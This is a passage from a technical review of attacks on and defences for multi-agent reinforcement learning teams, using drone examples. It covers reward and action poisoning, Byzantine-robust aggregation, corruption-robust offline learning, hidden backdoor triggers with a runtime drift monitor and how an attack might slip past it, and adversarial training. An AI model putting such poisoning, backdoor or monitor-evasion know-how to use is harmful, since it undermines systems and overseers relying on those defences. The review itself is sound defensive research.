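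An attacker who can change both actions and rewards needs neither condition. It can remove any advantage of leaving the target, whether in immediate reward or in later states, without knowing the game or the learning algorithm. The target actions only have to pay more than zero on average, and the agents' regret has to grow more slowly than the number of steps. Regret here compares an agent's total reward with that of the best single policy in hindsight. If $\mathcal{R}(T)$ bounds each agent's regret over $T$ steps, $n$ is the number of agents and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average reward for a target action, then

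$$\mathbb{E}[\text{loss}]\le\frac{n\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le\frac{2n\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

Suppose five drones train for a million steps, each with a regret of at most 1,000, and target actions yield a reward of at least 0.5. The drones then depart from the target in at most 10,000 of their five million decisions, or 0.2%, and the attack cost is at most 20,000. Lower regret reduces both bounds, so improving an ordinary learning algorithm can lower the attack cost of steering the team.

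If the attacker knows only which outcomes it prefers, it must first explore the game to find a suitable target. Liu and Lai show that the loss and cost of such an attack on V-learning, a decentralised algorithm, grow no faster than $K^{2/3}$ over $K$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For a million episodes, $K^{2/3}$ is 10,000.

Liu and Lai leave defences to future work, but their conditions suggest a precaution. If every drone keeps a tamper-proof record of the actions it carried out, the attacker can no longer pass off one action as another and has to rely on altering rewards. A designer could then check whether the condition for the reward attack holds for the target policies that would do the most harm. If it doesn't, this attack is unavailable, but another might still work because the condition is only sufficient.

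### Combining parameters when one report is false

Some teams train without a central computer, for instance to keep each agent's rewards private. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) aims to protect one such method. Each agent estimates the team's average reward and value from its own experience, sends the parameters of these estimates to its neighbours, and averages the parameters it receives with its own. Averaging spreads information about everyone's rewards through the network, but it also lets a single selfish agent mislead all the others into learning policies that serve its own goal.

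Robust aggregation changes only the last of these steps. Suppose a drone combines five reports of two weights each, including its own. The honest reports are (5, 5), (4, 5), (6, 5), (5, 4) and (5, 6). An attacker replaces (5, 5) with (105, 5).

| Rule for combining reports | Five honest reports | One false report |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (5, 5) | (25, 5) |
| Median of each weight | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
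| Medoid | (5, 5) | (6, 5) |
| Soft-medoid, temperature 1 | (5, 5) | (5.46, 5) |

The medoid is the report with the smallest total distance to all the others:

$$\mathrm{Med}(X)=\arg\min_{y\in X}\sum_{j}\|x_j-y\|.$$

After the attack, (6, 5) has a total distance of 103.8, the next-best reports have 104.8, and the false one has 400. The medoid is always one of the reports, so the attacker can influence which honest report is selected. Here the false report causes the selection of (6, 5), the honest report nearest to it.

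Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, proposed this rule for agents that share parameters in 2022, together with a softer version. The soft-medoid is a weighted average in which report $i$ has the weight

$$s_i=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_i\|\big)}{\sum_q\exp\big(-\tfrac1T\sum_j\|x_j-x_q\|\big)}.$$

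A temperature $T$ close to zero gives the medoid, and a very high one gives the mean. At a temperature of 100, the false report in the example still has 1.3% of the weight, enough to move the first number to 6.29.

Bhowmick and colleagues prove that agents using either rule converge when the models are linear and nobody attacks. For training under attack, they calculate the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of false reports that can push the result arbitrarily far away. Out of $n$ reports, it takes $\lfloor(n+1)/2\rfloor$ false ones, so three out of five. With only two reports, one false report is enough, because each is equally far from the other and either could be the medoid. Below the breakdown point, the result stays bounded, but the policy may still be bad.

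The experiments used eight agents that learned simulated control tasks in separate environments, so an attacked agent could harm the others only through the parameters it shared. Half of the agents had one neighbour. The attacker knew the algorithm and the network, and altered one agent's parameters to steer a particular neighbour. Bhowmick and colleagues designed one attack against the mean and another against the median of each weight. Each of these rules did poorly under the attack designed for it, and the attack on the mean was stronger. The medoid also did worse under attack, while the soft-medoid earned the highest average reward under both attacks, as it had without one. However, neither attack targeted the medoid or the soft-medoid, so the comparison favours them. The Go programs in the previous section also looked safe until researchers trained new attackers against them.

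### An attacker who is present at every step

A false report that changes the result only slightly can still matter if the attacker repeats it throughout training. Figura and colleagues study Byzantine agents that repeatedly send such reports while also acting in the shared environment.

A common defence is trimming, in which an agent discards the $m$ largest and $m$ smallest values it receives for each weight and averages the rest. If it receives 4, 5, 5, 6 and 105 for one weight, trimming one value from each end leaves an average of 5.33. An attacker can avoid this by keeping every false weight within the honest range. With 1,000 weights whose inputs all equal 1, raising each weight by 0.01 raises the predicted value by 10. Figura and colleagues therefore convert each neighbour's parameters into a single number, an estimate of that neighbour's prediction error in the current situation,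 and trim those numbers instead. The attacker can then influence the result through only one number per round, however many parameters it sends.

The proof shows that the honest agents' estimates stay bounded and come to agree, and that their policies approach a bounded neighbourhood of a local optimum. It assumes that each honest agent has at most $m$ Byzantine neighbours, that the network is connected well enough to work after trimming, and that the Byzantine agents' policies eventually stop changing. The result therefore doesn't cover an attacker who keeps switching tactics. The optimum is also defined with the attackers present, so it may be far below what the team could earn without them.

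*Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, September 2026 preprint) obtains a stronger guarantee by assuming a weaker attacker. The attacker can corrupt up to $F$ transmissions at every step, but the paper assumes that all the agents are honest. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, who forward them to their own neighbours, so most messages arrive by several routes. An agent uses a message only if enough identical copies arrive.

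In a team of five drones that can all reach one another, each drone receives four copies of every teammate's parameters, one directly and three through the others. If the attacker can corrupt one transmission per step, at least three copies still match, and at most one is false. Requiring three matching copies keeps every honest message and rejects every false one. In larger or sparser networks, where the attacker can corrupt $F$ transmissions per step, the defence needs a number $r$ greater than $2F$ such that any two agents share either at least $r$ routes or at most $r-2F-1$. The pairs with at least $r$ routes must also connect the whole team. Each agent then accepts a message if at least $r-F$ copies match.

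Lee and Panagou prove that, with linear models and suitable learning rates, the parameters converge to the same limits as without an attack, even if the attacker corrupts a transmission at every step. But if someone hijacks drone 4 and has it send the same false parameters to everyone, its teammates accept them because all four copies agree. Lee and Panagou cite earlier work showing that learning optimal policies is generally impossible with Byzantine agents, so their guarantee covers only attacks on communication links.

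### Learning from a partly corrupted data set

Copies help protect messages, but a team that learns from old flight records usually has only one record of each flight. Corruption-robust learning assumes that some records are false and limits how much they can worsen the policy. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who can inspect the data and replace a share $\epsilon$ of it with anything. The learner works backwards from the last step, as in robust value iteration, but estimates values with methods designed to resist outliers and uses pessimistic estimates where data are scarce.

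The result depends on how well the data cover the game. In a favourable case, the gap between the learned strategies and an equilibrium is at most on the order of

$$H^2d\,\epsilon+\frac{H^{3/2}f(d)}{\sqrt K},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $d$ the number of features, $K$ the number of recorded episodes and $f$ a polynomial. More data shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. No algorithm can avoid such a term, because Nika and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the order of $Hd\epsilon$.

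If an attacker changes 1,000 records and then stops, the corrupted share falls from 10% to 0.1% as the data set grows from 10,000 records to a million, so the first term falls a hundredfold. If the attacker is always present and corrupts 1% of new records, the first term never shrinks. Lee and Panagou's attacker is also always present but leaves no permanent error, because honest copies of each message outnumber the false ones.

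The share of corrupted records can also be misleading when corruption is concentrated. To find an equilibrium, a learner needs records of the equilibrium strategies and of what happens when one player departs from them. In Liu and Lai's combined attack, described earlier, at most 0.2% of decisions were corrupted, but these included every decision in which a drone tried something other than the target, so the data would contain no honest evidence about the alternatives. Nika and colleagues' bounds weaken when this coverage is poor. If the honest data provide only the minimum necessary coverage, the error grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$, unless a further condition on the features holds. Without uniform coverage, the learner also has to know $\epsilon$.

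Checking records for contradictions may not expose the attack, because the edited data can be consistent with a game other than the one the agents will play. *Data Poisoning to Fake a Nash Equilibrium in Markov Games* (Wu, McMahan and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who edits data from a two-player game to make a chosen joint policy look like its only equilibrium. The attack succeeds exactly when that policy is the only equilibrium of every game that fits the edited data.

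*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends corruption-robust learning to any number of agents and to data without rewards. Each record contains two episodes and, for each agent, a label showing which episode is better for that agent. The learner estimates every agent's rewards from these labels with a method that resists outliers. It then looks for the joint policy with the smallest Nash gap, which is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own policy.

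When the data have good coverage in every direction, the part of the gap due to corruption grows almost in proportion to $n\epsilon$, where $n$ is the number of agents. If the data cover only an equilibrium and departures from it by one agent at a time, that part grows with $n\sqrt\epsilon$. When 1% of records are false, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 but $\sqrt\epsilon$ is 0.1, and the designer has to remove three quarters of the false records to halve $\sqrt\epsilon$. Both algorithms take too much computation to be practical. Nika and colleagues obtain a faster algorithm, also with a $\sqrt\epsilon$ term, by aiming for a coarse correlated equilibrium, which can be a poor outcome for a team.

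### Hidden triggers

A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears, so ordinary tests can miss the backdoor. The trigger can be a patch in an image or a sequence of events. *BLAST* (2025) presents a backdoor attack on cooperative teams. It also describes earlier work on traffic control in which a particular combination of vehicle positions and speeds made a car brake, causing a crash or a jam. In competitive games, an opponent can activate the backdoor with its own legal moves.

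The guarantees for corrupted data cover only some of these cases. If a strategy is close to an equilibrium of a two-player game with opposed interests, no opponent can harm it much more than they could harm an equilibrium strategy, even by using legal moves as a trigger. A pattern painted on a roof may not be part of the game that the theorem describes, in which case the guarantee wouldn't apply.

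Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, address a defender who downloads a finished policy, can't retrain it, and doesn't know what the trigger looks like. Their defence monitors the policy while it runs. In the single-agent version, the defender first records how often the policy chooses each action in clean runs. If action $k$ has a mean probability of $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma_k$, the drift score for the current probabilities $p_k$ is

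$$\frac12\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2,$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose a drone usually climbs with a probability of 0.2, holds its height with 0.7 and descends with 0.1, and each standard deviation is 0.1. Probabilities of 0.25, 0.65 and 0.1 give a score of 0.25, while 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 give 9. If the score exceeds the 95th percentile of clean runs for five steps in a row, the defence replaces the policy's action with a typical one half of the time.

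Teams need an adapted version of the detector, partly because a trigger can affect drift scores differently from game to game. Policies with a trigger had more scattered scores than clean policies in a single-agent game, but unusually concentrated scores in a competitive game, where a detector that flagged only high scores would miss them.

The table compares win rates. BIRD and SHINE are earlier defences that try to reconstruct the trigger and then retrain the policy. COMA, like QMIX, is a method for training cooperative teams, and the other three columns cover competitive games between simulated robots.

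| | QMIX | COMA | Runner and blocker | Sumo | Run to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger, no defence | 99.1% | 95.1% | 48.7% | 33.0% | 49.9% |
| Trigger, no defence | 21.9% | 35.7% | 18.3% | 15.9% | 18.8% |
| Trigger, ordinary retraining | 82.6% | 82.3% | 27.7% | 27.8% | 37.4% |
| Trigger, BIRD | 95.1% | 93.6% | 43.6% | 29.3% | 42.4% |
| Trigger, SHINE | 98.6% | 88.1% | 47.2% | 35.8% | 45.2% |
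| Trigger, BehaviorGuard | 96.9% | 94.2% | 47.8% | 36.6% | 49.7% |

BehaviorGuard restored nearly all of the lost performance and made little difference to the win rate when there was no trigger. SHINE did slightly better than BehaviorGuard with QMIX but worse in the other four settings. When the trigger was a sequence of agents' actions in a cooperative team, BehaviorGuard recovered 95% of the loss, compared with 84% for SHINE and 82% for BIRD. In single-agent tests, BehaviorGuard took 35 minutes and SHINE took almost seven hours.

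The defence depends on reliable clean runs, and Yu and colleagues expect that it may need recalibrating when the policy or its opponents change. They haven't yet tested it against an attacker who trains the policy to keep its drift score low. An attacker might not need to keep the score low, because the defence makes its first correction only after five suspicious steps in a row. If a trigger makes two nearby drones turn towards each other, they could collide before then.

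## What goes wrong when a team is trained against the wrong attacker?

Each defence so far prepares a team for one attacker model, but the real attacker may not match it. The attacker may be weaker than assumed, in which case the team gives up return for protection it doesn't need. It may attack a different point, for example the radio link when the team has trained with false altimeter readings. Or it may attack where the designer expected but behave differently from the attacker the team trained against.

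### An attacker assumed too strong

Unnecessary caution lowers a team's return, as when drone A Guards against a loyal partner and loses four points a round. Kazari and Dán measured this loss in trained teams by comparing ordinary MAPPO, which has no defence, with three earlier defences. EIR-MAPPO estimates which teammate is hostile. Gen-Maxmin is their adaptation of the method of Liu and colleagues, in which the attacker has only partial control, here on about half of the steps. RAP, which they adapted from a single-agent method, trains against a population of attackers that all try to minimise the return.

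After training, ten attackers each took over one agent at a time, for 50 episodes per victim. Three came from training the three defences, and four from training BATPAL, the method Kazari and Dán developed. They trained the other three, ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, separately. ACT is trained only to minimise the team's reward. DYN-1 and DYN-2 are also trained to behave normally enough to escape detection, and DYN-2 gives this more weight.

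The defences cost most in Level-Based Foraging, where five agents gather food that can be too heavy for one agent alone.

| Training | No attack | Average of ten attacks | DYN-2 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence (MAPPO) | 0.97 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Gen-Maxmin | 0.79 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| RAP | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| EIR-MAPPO | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.24 |

The scale exaggerates the differences, because 0 stands for a reward of 0.40 and 1 for a reward of 0.74. Without an attack, EIR-MAPPO earned about 18% less reward than MAPPO, RAP 12% less and Gen-Maxmin 8% less.

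Whether a defence improves average performance depends on how often attacks happen. If the ten attackers are equally likely, Gen-Maxmin does better than no defence only when more than 57% of episodes include an attack. For RAP, the figure is 92%. EIR-MAPPO does worse than no defence at any attack rate, because it did worse than MAPPO without an attack and slightly worse under attack. Against the attacker in the last column, which is trained to put more weight on looking normal than on doing harm, RAP and EIR-MAPPO did worse than a team with no defence.

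The assumption of a worst-case attacker may not be the only reason for these low scores, because EIR-MAPPO may also have learned this version of the task badly. In principle, its agents should cooperate fully once they believe that everyone is loyal. Li and colleagues, who developed it, found almost no loss of performance in their own foraging test, which had four agents and three items of food instead of five agents and ten items. BATPAL also trains against worst-case attackers, among others, and scored 1.00 without an attack.

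In other environments, the defenses often reduced performance only slightly. In a task where three agents spread out to cover different positions, EIR-MAPPO and Gen-Maxmin scored 0.97 and 0.94, close to MAPPO's 0.99, but RAP scored only 0.57. In the two main StarCraft battles, the defended teams won 94% to 100% without an attack, about as often as MAPPO. Win rates can miss the performance lost to caution, though, because a narrow win counts the same as a win with no units lost.

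An attacker can also be too strong for training to work, because a team that always fails learns little. M3DDPG had this problem when its perturbations were large. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies the problem in single simulated robots that learn to move while an attacker disturbs them. Under an unrestricted attacker, a walking robot spent much of its training close to the ground, tilted over and hardly moving, so it learned little about running.

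Their remedy changes the attacker's reward to

$$r_{\text{attacker}}=-\big(r_{\text{robot}}+R(s)\big),$$

where the risk $R(s)$ rises as the robot comes closer to failure. For example, suppose $R(s)$ is five times the number of metres by which the torso is below a height of one metre. A standing robot earns 1 point and has no risk, so the attacker gets −1. If the attacker knocks it down to 0.4 metres, the robot earns nothing, but the risk is 3 and the attacker gets −3. An ordinary attacker would have gained a point by knocking it over, while this one loses two.

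In a running task with five training runs per method, Wu, Zhang and colleagues found that a robot earned much higher returns when trained against an attacker that eased off in risky states than against one that ignored the risk. An attacker that pushed harder in those states made training unstable. They tested only one robot, not teams. The milder attacker also gives the robot less practice at recovering under continued attack, so the designer has to decide whether a real attacker would ease off in risky states.

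### An attacker expected in the wrong place

*Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) examines whether teams that cope well with one kind of interference also cope well with others. The researchers ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks, in which agents controlled robot hands, swarms of quadrotors, traffic or the voltage in a power grid. These experiments evaluated each of 3,060 combinations of task, training settings and random seed in 27 ways, once without interference and twice for each of 13 types of interference.

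| Point of access | Types of interference | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | Random noise; the error that changes the agent's behaviour most at that step; errors chosen by a trained attacker | All or one |
| Actions | Random actions; the action that looks worst at that step; actions chosen by a trained attacker | All or one |
| Environment | The worst of 50 random changes to conditions such as mass or maximum speed | All |

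The budget was 0.1 when the interference reached all agents and 0.2 when it reached only one. For actions, the budget is the probability that the attacker's choice replaces the agent's own. The paper's appendix, however, gives the trained attacker full control of its single victim, which is inconsistent with the 0.2 budget.

The two evaluations for each type measure different abilities. Robustness is the return while the interference lasts, and resilience is the return after it stops, starting from the state it left the team in. In one task, two quadrotors facing false observations reached roughly the right places but couldn't hold their positions, although they recovered well once the observations were accurate again. In another, they coped with extra obstacles, which left them close to the goal. Once the obstacles were removed, they started from there, accelerated too fast and overshot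 the goal.

For every pair of types, Li, Mao and colleagues calculated the Pearson correlation between the teams' scores. It is 1 if the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 if there is no linear relationship. If the teams that do best with noisy altimeters also do best when a drone takes random actions, the correlation is high, and a designer could learn something about the second problem by testing for the first.

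The correlations were lower between categories (observations, actions and the environment) than within them, and lower between interference with one agent and interference with all agents. The researchers conclude that robustness doesn't carry over between categories or from one agent to all agents. This conclusion goes further than their evidence in several ways.

They describe the categories as uncorrelated, but their test shows only that some correlations are lower than others. Their other results suggest that the correlations are well above zero. Return without interference correlated at more than 0.88 with robustness to changes in the environment. If it also correlated at 0.88 with robustness to false observations, the two kinds of robustness would have to correlate with each other at about 0.55 or more.

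The results also look more statistically significant than they should. The reported degrees of freedom imply 156 correlations in the comparison of observations, actions and environment, but 13 types form only 78 pairs, so the researchers seem to have counted each pair twice. Counting each pair once would roughly halve the test statistics. The difference between the three points of access would still be significant at the usual 5% level, but the difference between one agent and all agents would not.

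The most important limitation is that none of the teams in this analysis had trained with a defence. The correlations show whether ordinary teams that withstand one kind of interference also tend to withstand another, but not whether training against false observations would protect a team against hostile actions. Finding that out would require training teams against each kind of interference and testing them against all the others.

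Even so, the study hints at how training affects robustness. MADDPG coped better with disturbed actions than MAPPO and another PPO-based algorithm did, while those two coped better with disturbed observations. MADDPG adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training to make them explore. Li, Mao and colleagues think this noise explains its advantage. If so, the noise acted as a mild, unplanned simulated attacker.

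When the interference was mild, teams that received higher rewards without it usually received higher rewards with it too. This relationship weakened as the interference did more damage. A designer who expects only small sensor errors may therefore get most of the available protection from ordinary training, but the choice of attacker model matters more as the expected attacks become more severe.

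### Why protection can work in one direction only

Li, Mao and colleagues give EIR-MAPPO as an example of a defence that protects against hostile actions but not against false observations. They didn't test EIR-MAPPO themselves, and the paper they cite for this, which has the same lead author, reports the opposite. In that paper, Li and colleagues falsified the observations of one agent at a time, with budgets of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. EIR-MAPPO remained robust although it had never trained with false observations.

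There is a good reason to expect this result. False observations do harm by changing what the victim does, and a hijacker can make the victim do the same things directly. Let $v$ be the victim, $\pi^{-v}$ the other agents' policies and $\pi^v\circ\nu$ the victim's own policy when it acts on observations falsified by $\nu$. If the hijacker knows as much as the attacker who falsifies the observations, then

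$$\min_{\nu}J(\pi^{-v},\pi^v\circ\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\rho^v}J(\pi^{-v},\rho^v),$$

where $\rho^v$ can be any policy for the victim. The inequality holds because a victim that acts on false observations is following one of these policies. A team that guarantees 60 points against every possible hijacker of drone 4 therefore also guarantees 60 points against anyone who falsifies drone 4's readings.

But training a team against false observations doesn't ensure that it can withstand hostile actions. A false altimeter reading may make drone 4 climb or descend, but perhaps no reading would make it fly straight at drone 2, so a team that has practised only with false readings may never have seen a drone do this. In tests by Li and colleagues, a method trained against false observations withstood them but failed against hostile actions.

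The inequality also applies only when one agent is attacked. Half of the observation attacks in the larger study reached every agent, leaving no teammate with accurate observations to compensate for the others' mistakes. Training against a single hijacker gives no guarantee in that case, so EIR-MAPPO could withstand false observations in its developers' tests and still fail when every agent's observations are false.

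### Gains from settings alone

Some of the differences between defences may have little to do with the attacker model. Li, Mao and colleagues varied 15 hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as network size or learning rate) one at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these changes affected performance more than switching learning algorithms did.

They then combined the best settings for each task and compared the results with those from the default settings. They did the same for ERNIE, the defence that penalises abrupt changes of action.

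| Average improvement from better settings | Without a defence | With ERNIE |
|---|---|---|
| Return without interference | 52.6% | 89.4% |
| Robustness | 34.8% | 65.8% |
| Resilience | 60.3% | 83.0% |

These figures probably overstate what a designer would gain on a new task. The researchers chose the settings using the same three measures they then reported, so some settings may have scored best by luck. The ERNIE results are a somewhat fairer test because the researchers had picked the settings on teams without a defence, although they used the same tasks.

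On average, keeping the best version of a team from any point in training instead of the last one improved robustness by 13.6% and the other two measures by less than 3%. Letting the critic learn faster than the actors also helped, both alone and combined with other changes. Other recommendations are less certain. Switching off GAE, a standard method for estimating how much better an action was than expected, improved performance when it was the only change but had a negative effect in a regression on the combined settings.

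A designer still has to choose an attacker model when selecting the best version of a team. The researchers selected the version with the highest total for ordinary performance, robustness and resilience. The robustness and resilience scores depend on which interference they simulated, so a different set of attacks could favour a different version.

So when defences are compared, the better-tuned method may win even if its attacker model is no better than its rival's. This matters for the next results because the researchers who ran the comparison also chose some of the settings for the competing methods.

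### An attacker that is too specific

A team can train against an attacker that is strong enough and enters at the right point, yet learn only how to beat that attacker. Kazari and Dán tested for this by swapping the attackers that the defences had trained against. The table shows the percentage of battles won in 2s3z, a StarCraft battle with five agents on the team. The last column is for teams that had trained against the attacker they faced and knew which one it was.

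| Attacker | No defence | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 | 98 | 94 | 100 |
| From EIR-MAPPO's training | 0 | 20 | 4 | 17 | 65 |
| From Gen-Maxmin's training | 8 | 15 | 64 | 47 | 69 |
| From RAP's training | 0 | 19 | 1 | 58 | 64 |
| ACT | 0 | 35 | 22 | 20 | 75 |
| DYN-1 | 10 | 27 | 12 | 21 | 83 |
| DYN-2 | 38 | 56 | 57 | 74 | 90 |

Gen-Maxmin won 64% of battles against its own attacker, close to the 69% won by a team that knew that attacker. Against the attackers from the other two defences, it won only 4% and 1%, even though teams that knew those attackers won about 65%. Gen-Maxmin also did much better against its own attacker than against these two in all five other environments. The average gap was smallest in the task where three agents spread out, where Gen-Maxmin scored 0.83 against its own attacker and 0.47 and 0.54 against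 the others.

EIR-MAPPO, however, did poorly against all three of the exchanged attackers, including its own, with win rates between 15% and 20%. Overfitting to one attacker therefore can't explain its poor results here. By contrast, when its developers tested it in a smaller StarCraft battle, it came close to the highest possible return under attack.

A team's worst-case return is a lower bound on its return against every attacker in the uncertainty set, so perfect worst-case training would prevent such drops against those attackers. When a team wins 64% of battles against its training attacker but only 4% against a new one, either the new attacker is outside the set or training did not find the most harmful attacker in it.

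Gen-Maxmin's attacker acted on only about half of the steps, while EIR-MAPPO's attacker controls its victim at every step, so some of the drop may come from Gen-Maxmin's attack budget being too small. A small budget is unlikely to explain why RAP's win rate fell from 58% against its own attackers to 17% against EIR-MAPPO's, since Kazari and Dán mention no such limit for RAP. RAP's training apparently didn't include a much more harmful way to attack.

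A team can end up training against the wrong attacker because the attacker learns through small changes that each make it more harmful. It may get stuck at a local optimum, where every small change makes it less harmful even though a completely different strategy would do more damage. The team then learns to beat this attacker and may overfit, meaning its responses rely on details that other attackers don't share.

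Suppose a hijacked drone can either block a street or lure its teammates away from their districts. The other drones can fly around it, ignore it or spread out, with the following scores.

| Team's response | Drone blocks | Drone lures |
|---|---|---|
| Fly around it | 8 | 1 |
| Ignore it | 2 | 7 |
| Spread out | 5 | 5 |

If training finds only the blocking attack, the team learns to fly around the hijacked drone and scores 8, but the true worst-case value of this policy is 1. Spreading out would guarantee 5 but scores lower during training, so a designer who compared the policies by their training scores would choose the one that fails against the other attack.

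Training against varied attackers doesn't solve the problem if they all share the same limit. ROMANCE trains against attackers that behave differently but can act on only a limited number of steps. In the same StarCraft battle, it won 97% of the time without an attack but 5% to 7% against ACT, DYN-1 and DYN-2, which can act throughout the battle. Kazari and Dán call this comparison unfair to ROMANCE because it wasn't designed for such attackers. But a team could face the same mismatch in practice if its designer misjudged how many steps an attacker can act on.

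Training against attackers can make a team perform worse than one with no defence. In the task where three agents spread out, RAP scored lower than MAPPO both without an attack and against each of the ten attackers. This may be due to a problem in how Kazari and Dán adapted RAP to teams.

They were also testing competitors of their own method. They used the original code for EIR-MAPPO but had to adapt Gen-Maxmin and RAP. They also chose Gen-Maxmin's learning rates and the attacker's degree of control, and Gen-Maxmin's developers might have achieved better results with it. The paper gives the scores without error bars. The drop from 64% to 4% or less is too large to be noise in 50 battles per victim, but another training run might produce a different policy. An independent comparison in which each method's developers chose the settings would be more convincing.

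### More than one compromised agent

EIR-MAPPO and the main comparison by Kazari and Dán assume that at most one agent is compromised. This is reasonable if agents fail independently. If each of five drones has a 2% chance of failing during a flight, the chance that two or more fail is about 0.4%. But if all five run the same software and an attacker has a 2% chance of finding a flaw in it, the chance of losing several at once could be 2%. An attacker who has taken over one drone also has a reason to try the next.

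Li and colleagues describe attacks on several agents as a straightforward extension of their model. The mathematics extends easily, but the team's task can become much harder. Kazari and Dán also tested several hostile agents acting together in the ten-agent StarCraft battle. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Hostile agents | Gen-Maxmin, ACT | RAP, ACT | Gen-Maxmin, DYN-1 | RAP, DYN-1 |
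|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79 | 78 | 70 | 78 |
| 2 | 6 | 24 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first row comes from the main comparison and the others from a separate test, so the rows may differ in training as well as in the number of attackers. BATPAL also won no battles against three agents controlled by ACT, even though it had trained with three hostile agents. The paper doesn't include a team prepared in advance for this attack, so it isn't clear whether seven loyal agents could have won.

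Assuming a single attacker can also mislead a team that tries to identify hostile members. Suppose drones 2 and 4 are both hijacked, and drone 4 attacks openly while drone 2 behaves normally. A team that applies Bayes' rule under this assumption becomes certain that drone 4 is hostile and therefore that drone 2 is loyal. The attacker has sacrificed drone 4 to make the team trust drone 2. A trained belief network could make the same mistake, because no training episode had more than one hostile agent.

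Allowing for more attackers also means training against many more possible groups of hostile agents. Kazari and Dán name this as the main drawback of extending their method. A designer can leave out some of these groups if the system's structure makes them unlikely. For example, if drones 1 and 2 share a radio controller and each of the other three has its own, it makes sense to train more against a joint attack on drones 1 and 2 than against one on drones 1 and 5.

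## How can a team prepare for an attacker whose aim is unknown?

A designer who doesn't know what an attacker wants can't choose one simulated attacker to train against. The designer can instead train against many, or prepare several policies and switch between them once attacks begin. A more recent method sorts attackers by how much harm they do and trains a single policy to recognise and handle each level.

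### Training against a population

Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, illustrate the trouble with a single attacker by imagining a robot that walks east while an attacker controls the wind. If the wind at some spot always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north there, and it may fall over when the wind stops or turns. Their method, RAP, trains $n$ attackers and picks one at random for each episode:

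$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\nu_1,\dots,\nu_n}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\nu_i).$$

The attackers start from different random networks, and each learns only from its own episodes. Nothing else keeps them from becoming alike.

The hijacked drone from the previous section, which could block a street or lure its teammates away, shows how this can help. Flying around it scored 8 against blocking and 1 against luring, while spreading out scored 5 against both. If all four attackers in a population block, the team learns to fly around. If one attacker then discovers luring, the team's score against it falls from 8 to 1, but flying around still averages 6.25 across all four, so the team doesn't change its policy. Once two of the four lure, the average falls to 4.5 and spreading out becomes the better choice. But the team switches only if enough attackers discover luring, and the random starting points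 don't guarantee that.

Vinitsky and colleagues tested RAP on single simulated robots, where the attacker added small disturbances to the robot's actions. Robots trained against one attacker did well against it but very badly against attackers from other training runs. Robots trained against three attackers coped with attackers from other runs. Because the attackers in the group of three might have been weaker, the researchers also tested the robots with changed friction, which no attacker had simulated. The table shows the average rewards, with the last column for robots that trained with randomly varied mass and friction.

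| Robot | No attacker | One attacker | Three attackers | Five attackers | Varied mass and friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Two-legged runner | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Four-legged walker | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A population of attackers clearly helped the hopper, but the four-legged robot did about equally well with one, three or five attackers. The hopper's reward rose up to three attackers and then generally declined, perhaps because the total amount of training stayed the same, so each attacker got less of it.

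All RAP attackers try to minimise the return, so the population covers different ways of doing maximum harm but no other aims. The robots also had no memory, so they couldn't work out which attacker they were facing and had to use one compromise policy against all of them.

### Keeping several policies ready

*Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (Liu, Deng et al., 2024) avoids that compromise by training a small set of policies and choosing between them after deployment. The method, PROTECTED, defends a single agent against false observations. The agent draws a policy at random from the set before each episode, then uses the episode's total reward to make policies that do well more likely to be drawn again.

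The set should contain only policies that add something. A policy $\pi$ is dominated if some random mixture $\omega$ of the other policies does at least as well against every attacker:

$$J(\pi,\nu)\le\mathbb{E}_{\pi'\sim\omega}\big[J(\pi',\nu)\big]\quad\text{for all }\nu.$$

Suppose the set contains two policies, one that flies around the hijacked drone and one that ignores it. Ignoring it scores 2 against blocking and 7 against luring. Flying around it with probability 5/12 and ignoring it otherwise averages 4.5 against both attacks, so a policy of returning to base that always scored 3 would be dominated. Spreading out scores 5 against both attacks and is not dominated, because no mixture of flying around and ignoring can match that.

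PROTECTED builds the set one policy at a time. It trains each new policy together with an attacker that tries to maximise the new policy's lead over the best policy already in the set. If the set starts with flying around, the attacker would choose luring, because ignoring the drone then gains 6 points. Next, it would mix blocking and luring equally, because spreading out then gains 0.5 points over either existing policy. A designer who would accept a gap of 0.5 could stop before adding spreading out. Because this attacker maximises the new policy's lead rather than minimising the return, it can reveal situations in which a worst-case policy would be needlessly cautious.

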